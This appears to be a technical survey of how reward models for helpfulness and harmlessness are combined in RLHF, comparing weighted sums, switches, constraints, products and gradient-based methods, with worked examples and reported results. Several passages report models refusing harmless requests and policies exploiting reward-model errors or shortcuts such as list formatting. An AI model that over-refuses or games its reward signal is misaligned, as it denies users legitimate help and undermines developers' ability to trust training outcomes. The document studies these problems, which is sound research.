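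In this experiment, the two reward models were T5-base networks with 220 million parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, and the policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. A larger T5-XXL reward model scored the results, and a response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both goals. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. The advantage was largest far from the starting model, where policies trained on raw scores had begun to exploit errors in the reward models. In single-goal tests, the transform also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

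However, the measure of success itself requires meeting both goals, so it favours a method designed to do that. A weighted sum is designed to raise average scores and might have compared better on those. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the teachers, so it probably shares some of their errors. The reinforcement learning also used only prompts from the helpfulness data, which contain few of the requests where the two goals conflict most.

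Another limitation is that "and" treats the two goals symmetrically. In the lock example, the dangerous answer and the useless one have the same probability of being good on both. If a request has no answer that is both safe and useful, most developers would want the refusal to score higher, but this rule ensures that only if they set the references accordingly.

### Switching between the scores

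A developer can give safety priority by using only one score at a time. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its family of open models, describes such a rule. With both scores between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safe}} < 0.15,\\ R_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the lock request has the tag, only safety counts, so the full instructions score lowest and the outline, however useful, can at best tie with the refusal. In one of Meta's examples, the model wrote a complete scam email on request before safety training and refused afterwards.

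On untagged prompts, the threshold is the only protection against unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, a threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the responses it caught were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. On an untagged prompt, the rule would score those missed responses only on helpfulness.

The rule can also rank answers badly because it compares scores from two different models. Suppose the lock request is untagged, the refusal has a helpfulness score of 0.05, and the full instructions have a safety score of 0.12. The refusal is safe, so it receives its helpfulness score. The instructions fall below the safety threshold, so they receive their safety score and rank above the refusal. Meta's researchers standardise the combined scores, mainly to balance them against the KL penalty, but they do this after the switch, so the order doesn't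 change.

The harm from using the wrong model's score depends on the two specialist models. Meta's helpfulness model was nearly as accurate as its safety model on safety comparisons, at 62.8% against 64.5%. The safety model was less accurate than the helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons, at 56.2% against 63.2%, and the gap widened to 64.6% against 80.7% where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better. With these two models, scoring an ordinary prompt for safety therefore loses more information than scoring a risky prompt for helpfulness. Both mistakes would be serious with specialists like those of Bai and colleagues, which did much worse than chance on each other's comparisons.

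Meta's researchers compared two checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts and one without. Adding the prompts raised safety scores and made very unsafe responses rarer, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. But the scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the comparison doesn't show whether the switch works better than a weighted sum, because it tests only the effect of the added prompts.

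TARS, the training recipe in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, chooses the reward rule based only on the prompt's type, which is determined by its source dataset. On harmful prompts, a moderation classifier scores the answer in several categories of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. On harmless prompts, a general preference model supplies the reward.

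A refusal, a safe outline and a blank reply to a harmful prompt can therefore all earn the maximum. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising, responses became very short, and the model refused harmless requests too. The final recipe avoids this by mixing in ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The share of harmful prompts acts as a weight, and it ranged from 10% to 90% of 2,000 prompts in the experiments.

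TARS achieved a better trade-off between safety and refusals with split rewards than when the general preference model scored every prompt. This resembles the comparison with a joint teacher, but the general model was not trained on the specialists' combined labels, and the split version used a dedicated moderation classifier to score the harmful prompts. The improvement may come from that better safety classifier and not from the split.

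### Harmlessness as a constraint

Dai and colleagues use a limit on harm instead of a weight. Their Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harmfulness, where a higher cost means more harm. The policy maximises helpfulness subject to a limit $d$ on average cost:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d.$$

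To solve this, they use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty rate that changes during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective, leaving the KL term aside, as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r - \lambda(c - d)\big].$$

When the average cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, which penalizes harm more heavily. When the cost is below the limit, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. The policy therefore always trains on a weighted sum, with a weight that adjusts to how much harm the policy currently does.

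The cost limit is meaningful only if zero cost has a defined meaning. Safe RLHF therefore trains the cost model on comparisons and on labels marking each response as safe or unsafe, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains. Costs should then be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, and Dai and colleagues set the limit at zero.

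In the lock example, suppose the full instructions have a cost of 1, the outline 0 and the refusal −1. At $\beta = 1$, the multiplier settles at about 1.26, and the policy gives the three answers about 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. The policy meets the constraint exactly while still giving full instructions about 40% of the time, because the limit applies to the average cost and the refusals' negative costs offset the harm. Very cautious answers to some prompts can likewise offset dangerous answers to others.

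Once $\lambda$ has settled in Safe RLHF, the policy is the optimum of an ordinary weighted sum with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ on helpfulness (44% in this example) and a rescaled KL penalty. In theory, a fixed weight could therefore reach any trade-off that the constraint reaches, but the constraint saves the developer from searching for the right weight.

Real training may not converge so neatly. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the original algorithm had no guaranteed rate of convergence, and prove one for two variants. They assume that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. They also assume that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every action in every situation, which is not true of any language model.

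*BeaverTails* reports that Safe RLHF lowered the costs and raised the rewards of Alpaca-7B's responses. Since both improved, Alpaca-7B did not start on the trade-off frontier. The result does not show whether an adjusted multiplier beats a well-chosen fixed weight.

Chittepu and colleagues address the risk that a policy meets the limit in training but exceeds it afterwards. Their high-confidence version tightens the constraint by adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the cost:

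$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c] \le \tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit, and $K(\delta)$ grows as the developer demands more confidence. After training, the developer runs the policy on held-out prompts and computes an upper bound on its average cost from Student's *t*-distribution. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model. The probability of returning a policy that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$.

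In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$, the high-confidence version of Safe RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Another test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and five limits, with one run each. The high-confidence version met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met only the three loosest. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. For helpfulness, it rated the high-confidence version's answer better 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29. The rest were ties.

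The gain in helpfulness is suspicious. Every policy that satisfies the tighter constraint also satisfies the looser one, so tightening the constraint cannot raise the best attainable average reward. If the stricter method produced more helpful answers, the Safe RLHF run had probably stopped short of its optimum, and the comparison is better evidence about the training than about the constraint.

The guarantee covers the cost model's average output on prompts like those in the test, not how often the policy gives a dangerous answer. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses. That training doesn't determine what a cost of zero means, so a certificate that the average cost is below zero is hard to interpret. A weak cost model would make the certificate even less informative.

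*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which is directly relevant to the averaging problem. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off during decoding.

### Multiplying the scores

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the rule that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model gives a response a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1, and another gives it a safety score $s$ in the same range. The reward is

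$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A response that severely or definitely violates the content policy has $s = 0$, so it gets a reward of 0 however useful it is. For example, if the policy prohibits full lock-picking instructions, they get 0, while an outline with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.6 and a bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ gets 0.1. Unlike the switch, the product still rewards usefulness on a dangerous prompt.

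If the helpfulness model gave every refusal $h = 0$, refusing would get the same reward as the dangerous answer, and training would not favor it. OpenAI's model therefore gives credit for *indirect helpfulness*, such as a clear explanation and safe alternatives. A refusal that suggests calling a locksmith can get a much higher reward than a bare refusal.

Only a safety score of zero rules an answer out. A more detailed answer with $h = 0.9$ and a borderline safety score of 0.7 scores 0.63, slightly more than the outline. On borderline answers, helpfulness can offset some harm, as it does in a weighted sum.

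Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with the new method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and on malicious prompts the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale.

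Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. The new version also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. Reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the new one scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

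These results support the method as a whole more than the choice to multiply the two scores. The new version also learned from different example answers, which taught it to choose between answering fully, answering in general terms and refusing with alternatives, while the other version learned to refuse. The results therefore don't include a comparison between the product and a sum of the same two scores. The four-point scale also gives a hard refusal the lowest mark by definition, so part of the large gain on malicious prompts must come from replacing hard refusals with more informative ones.

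If the two scores are multiplied, the safety score should also be calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are safe. If the scorer is always nearly certain, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, and the policy learns little about which of two unsafe answers is worse. If the safety scores are nearly the same for every answer, the product effectively measures only helpfulness.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a safety model that takes plain-language safety rules as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. To teach it degrees of severity, they paired stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule and trained it to score a given response as less safe under the stricter version. On an outside benchmark of configurable rules, its calibration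 error was 0.076, compared with 0.156 to 0.249 for seven other safety models and judges.

They then used the product of the safety and helpfulness scores to train Mistral-7B, changing only the safety scorer. The results below are for reinforcement learning under a film-production company's rules.

| Safety scorer | Safety of trained policy | Helpfulness of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.78 | 4.28 |
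| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.87 | 3.49 |
| Configurable model | 0.81 | 4.93 |

The policy trained with the configurable model dominates the one trained with LlamaGuard. It is less safe than the one trained with the ordinary Llama model but much more helpful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that poorly calibrated scores push online training toward refusals. Across five sets of rules and two training methods, their configurable model always produced the best combined score, but that score multiplies safety by helpfulness, which is also what the training optimised. Their safety model has 8 billion parameters, slightly more than the student it trained, so the experiment does not show whether a weak teacher could be calibrated well enough.

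### What each rule gives up

Every rule fixes the balance before training starts, but the rules differ in what the developer has to set and what the teachers must supply.

| Rule | The developer sets | The teachers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One weight | Scores in comparable units |
| Transformed sum | A reference for each goal | Reference scores for each prompt |
| Switch | A threshold, or a mix of prompts | A reliable way to sort prompts or answers |
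| Constraint | A limit on average cost | A cost model with a meaningful zero |
| Product | How steeply safety scores fall | Calibrated scores from 0 to 1 |

A constraint lets a developer specify how much harm is acceptable, which is often easier than guessing a weight. But each training run produces only one point on the frontier. A developer who wants to see how much helpfulness a slightly looser limit would add has to train again, as Chittepu and colleagues did for each of their five limits. A weighted sum also needs a new run for each weight, and a transformed sum needs one whenever its references change.

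With a switch, the quality of the trade-off depends on how accurately prompts are sorted. If a classifier marks the lockout request as dangerous, the policy gets no reward for helping the many people who have lost a key. If it misses a dangerous request, safety may not count at all. A weighted sum is less sensitive to these errors because both scores still affect the reward on every prompt.

The product and the transformed sum can both favour the outline in the lock example, while the weighted sum cannot. But both rules need more from the reward models than a ranking. A small reward model may correctly score one answer as safer than another without reliably indicating whether either is safe enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a transformed sum beat a plain one using reward models of 220 million parameters, which is encouraging. The experiment did not vary the size of the reward models,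 though, so it cannot show whether the advantage shrinks as they become weaker.

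## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

In the lock example, a weighted sum can never rank the outline first. Its scores, (1, 1), are exactly halfway between those of the full instructions, (2, 0), and the refusal, (0, 2), so one of those two always scores at least as high. If a partial answer's scores lie above the line joining the other two, a weighted sum can reach a trade-off that neither specialist reaches. If they lie below it, no weight ranks the partial answer first, but a coin flip between the other two has better average scores anyway.

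### A partial answer above the line

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a safe partial answer scores 0.6 on both. The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For the helpful specialist, the multipliers are $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ for the full answer, $e^{6} \approx 403$ for the partial answer and 1 for the refusal, so the partial answer has a probability of 1.8%. For the harmless specialist, the multipliers for the full answer and the refusal are swapped. With equal weights, the combined scores are 0.5 for the full answer, 0.6 for the partial answer and 0.5 for the refusal. The multipliers are then about 148, 403 and 148, and the partial answer's probability rises to 58%.

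| Policy | Full | Partial | Refusal | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | (0.53, 0.53) |
| Helpful specialist | 98% | 2% | 0% | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Harmless specialist | 0% | 2% | 98% | (0.01, 0.99) |
| Coin flip between specialists | 49% | 2% | 49% | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Equally weighted sum | 21% | 58% | 21% | (0.56, 0.56) |

The equally weighted sum beats the coin flip on both goals. It also passes the test against either specialist at any training strength. The helpful specialist gives the partial answer with probability

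$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.4/\beta} + e^{-0.6/\beta}},$$

which peaks at 33.8% when $\beta$ is about 2.5, hardly more than the reference model's third. Its harmlessness never rises above the reference model's 0.53, so none of its checkpoints can dominate (0.56, 0.56). The same holds for the harmless specialist with the goals swapped.

However, this gain doesn't require two teachers, because a joint teacher that scored the answers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 would train the same policy. Whether a joint teacher can learn those scores depends on how consistently the raters choose.

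Suppose the joint teacher learns from equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Those judging helpfulness prefer the partial answer to the full one 40% of the time, and those judging harmlessness prefer it 65% of the time. The pooled share is 52.3%, so the teacher learns that the partial answer leads by 0.094. This is close to the correct average lead of 0.1, and the student gives the partial answer 56% of the time.

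Multiplying every score and $\beta$ by 10 leaves the policies trained by the specialists and their sum unchanged, but it makes the raters almost unanimous. They now prefer the partial answer to the full one 1.8% of the time on helpfulness and 99.8% of the time on harmlessness. The pooled share is 50.8%, so the joint teacher learns a lead of 0.03 instead of 1, and the student gives the partial answer only 34% of the time. Pooling loses the margins, which two separate teachers could keep.

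They keep them only if they can estimate such large gaps from rare disagreements, which a weak teacher may be unable to do. In the original example, if the helpfulness teacher underrated the partial answer by 0.3, that answer's share under the equally weighted sum would fall from 58% to 23%.

### A partial answer below the line

If the partial answer's scores drop to 0.4 each, its weighted sum is 0.4 at every weight. At weight $w$ on helpfulness, the full answer scores $w$ and the refusal $1-w$. One of these is always at least 0.5, so no weight can put the partial answer first.

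With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the full answer 42% of the time, the refusal 42%, and the partial answer 16%. It averages about 0.48 on each goal, slightly below the coin flip's 0.50.

The KL penalty causes this shortfall. The equally weighted policy has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the reference model, while the coin flip's overall distribution of answers has a divergence of 0.39. No policy at least as close to the reference model as the equally weighted one has a higher average combined score, because it would also do better on the training objective. If $\beta$ falls to 0.02, the partial answer nearly disappears and the average scores rise to 0.50. A fair comparison with a coin flip should therefore include each policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Otherwise, a weighted-sum policy that stays close to the reference model may look worse than it is.

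### Does the frontier have dips?

A common criticism of weighted sums is that they miss non-convex parts of the frontier, where it sags below a straight line between two attainable points. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. Each choice of weights sets the slope of a straight line, and training pushes that line outward until it last touches the attainable region. That last point of contact is never in a dip. They argue that the problem is especially serious for language models, because their scores depend on their parameters in a highly non-linear way.

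Lu, Herman and Yu give the opposing argument in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (2023), which extends the coin flip from two specialists to any two policies. A single policy that gives each answer with probability $p\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi_2(y \mid x)$ has average scores on the straight line between those of the two policies, so every point on that line is attainable as $p$ varies. The attainable region is therefore convex, so its frontier has no dips and every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum. A complicated relation between parameters and scores can make that maximum hard to find, but it doesn't change which averages are attainable when the policy can be any distribution over answers.

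A limit on the KL divergence from the reference model doesn't create dips either, because a mixture of two policies has a divergence no greater than the weighted average of theirs.

In practice, a sweep of weights can still leave a gap in the frontier. In the example with the partial answer at (0.4, 0.4), if $\beta$ is 0.01, the policy gives the full answer half the time at $w = 0.5$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $w = 0.55$. Someone who tried weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would see three isolated points and might conclude that the rest of the line could not be reached. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, note that the positive results of Lu, Herman and Yu need strong conditions on non-determinism and numerical stability.

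Experimental results are mixed on whether weighted sums can reach every optimal trade-off. *Panacea* (2024) describes a single model that adapts to any weighting of its objectives. The model produced convex fronts on alignment problems with up to ten objectives, as the theory predicts. But *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, which studies helpfulness and harmlessness, identifies a "Geometric Gap", where weighted sums cannot recover non-convex regions of the trade-off.

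These findings are compatible, because the convexity argument covers all possible policies and a particular network can produce only some of them. Suppose fine-tuning could only adjust a model's caution, moving it from full answers through partial answers to refusals. If partial answers scored 0.4 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the model's frontier would dip inward in the middle, and no weighted sum would select that part. A developer could still reach (0.5, 0.5) by choosing at random, with equal probability, between a copy that answers fully and a copy that refuses. A large student can produce a far wider range of policies than the model in this example, but a small adapter or a single network trained to follow every weighting may not.

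The argument also fails under greedy decoding, because a model that always gives its most probable answer cannot randomise. On a single prompt, the only attainable points are then the three answers, and the partial answer at (0.4, 0.4) is on the frontier even though no weight selects it. The problem mostly goes away across many prompts. If the model can tell the prompts apart, it can answer half of them in full and refuse the others, which averages (0.5, 0.5) without randomising.

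The criticism is also correct when a requirement applies to every answer rather than to the average. If each answer must score at least 0.4 on both goals, only the partial answer qualifies, however good a coin flip's averages are. This requirement is reasonable for an assistant, since refusing one request does not make a dangerous answer to another safe. It calls for a non-linear rule such as the product or the transformed sum.

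The points that a weighted sum misses matter little for average scores. Any point inside a dip lies below a straight line between two attainable points, so choosing at random between the policies at those two points, with suitable odds, gives better average scores.

### Chebyshev and hypervolume objectives

Chebyshev scalarization is a standard alternative to the weighted sum, and researchers often recommend it for non-convex frontiers. It measures how far each score falls short of an ideal value, and minimises the larger weighted shortfall. With an ideal score of 1 on both goals, the developer minimises

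$$\max\big\{\,w\,(1 - r_{\text{help}}),\;\; (1-w)\,(1 - r_{\text{safe}})\,\big\}.$$

When the partial answer scores (0.4, 0.4) and the weights are equal, its largest shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the full answer and the refusal. The formula therefore ranks the partial answer first, which no weighted sum could do. This holds only if the developer applies the formula to each answer separately. If the developer applies it to average scores instead, a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal ranks higher, because its averages are (0.5, 0.5) and its shortfall is 0.25.

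A hypervolume objective trains several policies together and rewards them for covering as much of the plane as possible. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, call their version HaM. For two policies with normalised scores $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$, it maximises

$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 - \min(a_1, a_2)\,\min(b_1, b_2).$$

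This is the pair's hypervolume measured from (0, 0). Better scores enlarge the two policies' rectangles, and moving the policies apart shrinks the overlap that the last term subtracts. If the frontier were the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the best pair would be (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The method therefore spaces its policies along a frontier where nearby weights might otherwise give nearly the same policy or policies at opposite ends.

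In HaM, Mukherjee and colleagues used five policies that shared one network except for the final layer. They trained these on existing responses, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. They compared HaM with an ordinary weighted sum of the same training objectives and with Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired scores in the prompt. On helpfulness and harmlessness, HaM dominated both alternatives with OPT-350M, but only the weighted sum with OPT-6.7B. It dominated neither when they further trained the smaller model on its own responses.

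The reward models were based on GPT-2 large, so in the OPT-6.7B test they were much smaller than the policy they trained. This is one of the few results here from weak reward models, although the same models apparently also scored the outcome. Each point on these frontiers is a policy's average on one cluster of similar prompts, not on the whole test set. A policy can reach the frontier by doing well on one kind of prompt, so its place there is weaker evidence of its overall trade-off.

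### When the gradients conflict

Even if some weight could lead to a good policy, training may not find it. An objective's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and two gradients conflict when a step along one lowers the other objective. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* describes an "Optimization Gap" on helpfulness and harmlessness, where conflicting gradients made behaviour fragmented across weightings. In its experiments, addressing only this gap or only the geometric one was not enough.

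Suppose a model has two parameters, a helpfulness gradient of (3, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1). The average of the gradients is (1, 0.5). A small step in that direction changes helpfulness in proportion to $3 \times 1 = 3$ and harmlessness in proportion to $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. The step improves the weighted sum but makes harmlessness worse, although other directions would improve both. The table compares the average with three alternatives. The steps differ in length, so the signs and ratios matter more than the sizes.

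| How the gradients combine | Direction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | (1, 0.5) | +3.00 | −0.50 |
| Smallest combination (MGDA) | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| Smallest after rescaling (GAPO) | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.44 | +0.21 |
| Average with a correction (CAGrad) | (0.68, 0.82) | +2.05 | +0.13 |

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the objectives' gradients. If that vector is not zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, the policy is *Pareto stationary*, meaning no small step can improve all objectives at once. Every unconstrained optimum on the frontier is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary policy need not be on the frontier.

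Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate, even when one is nearly optimized and another is far from it. Its update direction also depends mainly on the smallest gradient, which often belongs to the objective that needs the least improvement. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length, or by its squared length in a second version, so that objectives with larger gradients improve faster.

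In the first version with two objectives, the shortest combination is always halfway between the rescaled gradients. GAPO therefore amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change at every step, each inversely proportional to the size of its gradient. This automatically corrects for badly matched units, which may account for much of GAPO's benefit.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B using Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, which have about as many parameters as Mistral-7B. They calculated the gradients only for the last layer, to save memory. The table shows average scores on held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

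| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.3 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Helpful specialist | 9.5 | −11.8 | 39% |
| Harmless specialist | −7.2 | 13.1 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 1.8 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.3 | 5.9 | 80% |
| GAPO, first version | 7.5 | 7.9 | 84% |

GAPO easily beats choosing at random between the specialists, which would give a harmlessness score of about −8.7 with the odds set to match GAPO's helpfulness. But this is an easy test, because the starting model also beats a random choice between them. Each specialist had become much worse at the other goal, and the harmless one refused most prompts.

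In a more informative comparison, Li and colleagues trained policies with GAPO and with an ordinary weighted sum at four weightings, using a version of GAPO that applies the developer's weights to the rescaled gradients. GAPO did better in most cases at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on helpfulness, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The same two models supplied the training signal and these scores, so part of any gain could come from exploiting their errors. In a separate test, GPT-4o also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF, judging helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on red-teaming prompts.

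CAGrad, the last method in the table, keeps the developer's weighted average and adds a correction of limited size toward a direction that helps the objective doing worst. In the example, a correction 40% as long as the average is enough to improve both objectives. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that the correction could overshoot in language models and favour the objective the developer cared less about. Their method, RACO, therefore caps the weight on each objective's gradient in the correction at the developer's weight for that objective. If the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's correction mixes the gradients 0.3 to 0.7, RACO changes the mix to 0.3 to 0.2 and then rescales the correction to its full length.

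RACO applies this to two DPO losses, one for each set of preference labels, so it needs no reward models. Chen and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, any policy it converges to is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, where that loss has zero gradient. The correction may therefore help training avoid a bad path or reach a different critical point, but it doesn't add trade-offs that training on a weighted loss could never converge to.

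Chen and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on BeaverTails. Across five weightings, RACO gave a better trade-off than either a plain weighted DPO loss or AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. When the weights strongly favoured harmlessness, RACO was slightly less harmless than the other two methods but much more helpful.

GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. At a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's win rates against each baseline on each model ranged from 53% to 77%. At equal weights they ranged from 47% to 71%, with three of the eight below 50%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half a win. If so, each has a standard error of about 5 points, and many of the results near 50% show no clear difference.

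A summarisation experiment in the same paper shows where gains on both objectives can come from. Chen and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. These goals disagreed in 60% of the training pairs, where the better summary was the longer one. They measured success on each goal by $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected summary. When the goals disagree about a pair, their measures are $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$, which add up to 1, so any gain on one goal is an equal loss on the other. RACO raised both measures where the baselines often raised only one, so at least some of the improvement must have come from pairs on which the goals agreed.

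Calculating a separate gradient for each objective takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which avoids this by working with *advantages* instead. A response's advantage on an objective is how much better it scores than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and then takes the weighted average closest to zero, which is the smallest of the resulting values.

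Applied to each answer separately, this rule reinforces only answers that are above average on both goals. In the three-answer example with the partial answer at (0.6, 0.6), the reference model averages 0.53 on both goals, so training reinforces only the partial answer. With the partial answer at (0.4, 0.4), the average is 0.47 and no answer is above it on both goals. All three advantages become zero and training stops at (0.47, 0.47), although a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal would reach (0.50, 0.50). He and Maghsudi prove convergence to a Pareto stationary point, but because PAMA discards negative advantages, its update can be zero even when both goals could still be improved.

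PAMA steadily increased harmlessness in a test on LLaMA-2 7B with harmlessness and response length as the two goals. With a fixed weighted sum, harmlessness levelled off at a lower value, and with a variant of MGDA it fluctuated. The harmlessness reward model was again GPT-2 large, so this is another case of a weak teacher training a stronger student. However, length conflicts with harmlessness much less directly than helpfulness does, since a long answer can easily be harmless.

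### Objectives that improve at different speeds

One objective can get worse during training even when the gradients do not conflict in the usual sense. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference, and explain it with a simple law. Consider a training step that changes each answer's probability from $p(y)$ to $p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}$, divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is the size of the step. For a small step, the average of any reward $r_m$ changes by about

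$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's current answers. An objective therefore improves if the answers with high combined scores also tend to score well on that objective.

The range of safe weights can be narrow. In the three-answer example, with the partial answer at (0.6, 0.6) and a uniform starting policy, both goals improve at first only if the weight on helpfulness is between 0.493 and 0.507. The partial answer ranks first over a wider range, from 0.4 to 0.6. At a weight of 0.55, harmlessness starts at 0.53, falls to about 0.45 as full answers become more common, and rises towards 0.60 only when the partial answer replaces them, so a developer who stopped training early would conclude that the weight was wrong.

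Lu and Jiang tested seven ways of combining objectives, including fixed weights, Chebyshev scalarization, MGDA and PAMA, on models trained to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. Every method showed interference between the objectives on some models. With fixed weights, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B quickly lost accuracy as its answers became shorter and clearer, but Qwen3-1.7B could improve on all three goals under the same training.

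Lu and Jiang attribute the difference between models partly to how much probability the starting model gives the best answer. This matters because training cannot easily reinforce a partial answer that the student almost never writes. Their method adjusts the weights to keep every covariance positive, and it gave the most balanced results. They did not test it on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the rewards come from learned teachers rather than fixed rules.

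In the earlier work on dynamic reward weighting, Lu and colleagues found that models quickly learned to be brief but took much longer to become accurate. Fixed weights keep the same emphasis on an objective even after it has stopped improving. Their gradient-based method gives more weight to an objective if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. Starting from equal weights, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

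They trained Qwen3-8B with three reinforcement learning algorithms and compared the method with three fixed weightings. With GRPO, responses on the method's frontier averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 for the fixed weightings, at about the same accuracy. With REINFORCE, the method's accuracy was 80%, compared with about 76% for the fixed weightings. With RLOO, the method's responses were shorter, but one fixed weighting was one percentage point more accurate. None of the fixed weightings gave brevity a weight as low as 0.2, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from changing the weights and how much from ending up with better ones.

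A second method in the same paper is for developers who already know what weights they want. When a checkpoint expands the frontier's hypervolume, the method multiplies the next step's rewards by a larger factor. The factor is the same for every objective, so it changes the strength of training but not the balance between objectives. Standard GRPO should cancel even that effect, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Under GRPO, the method's accuracy differs from that of fixed weights by at most about two percentage points in either direction, so the differences may be noise.

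Lu and colleagues also re-implemented PAMA, whose code was not public, and it did badly. Its accuracy was 34% to 38%, compared with at least 75% for fixed weights, and its responses averaged more than 1,900 tokens. PAMA's rule rewards a response only if it is above average on all three goals, which may have left the model too little to learn from.

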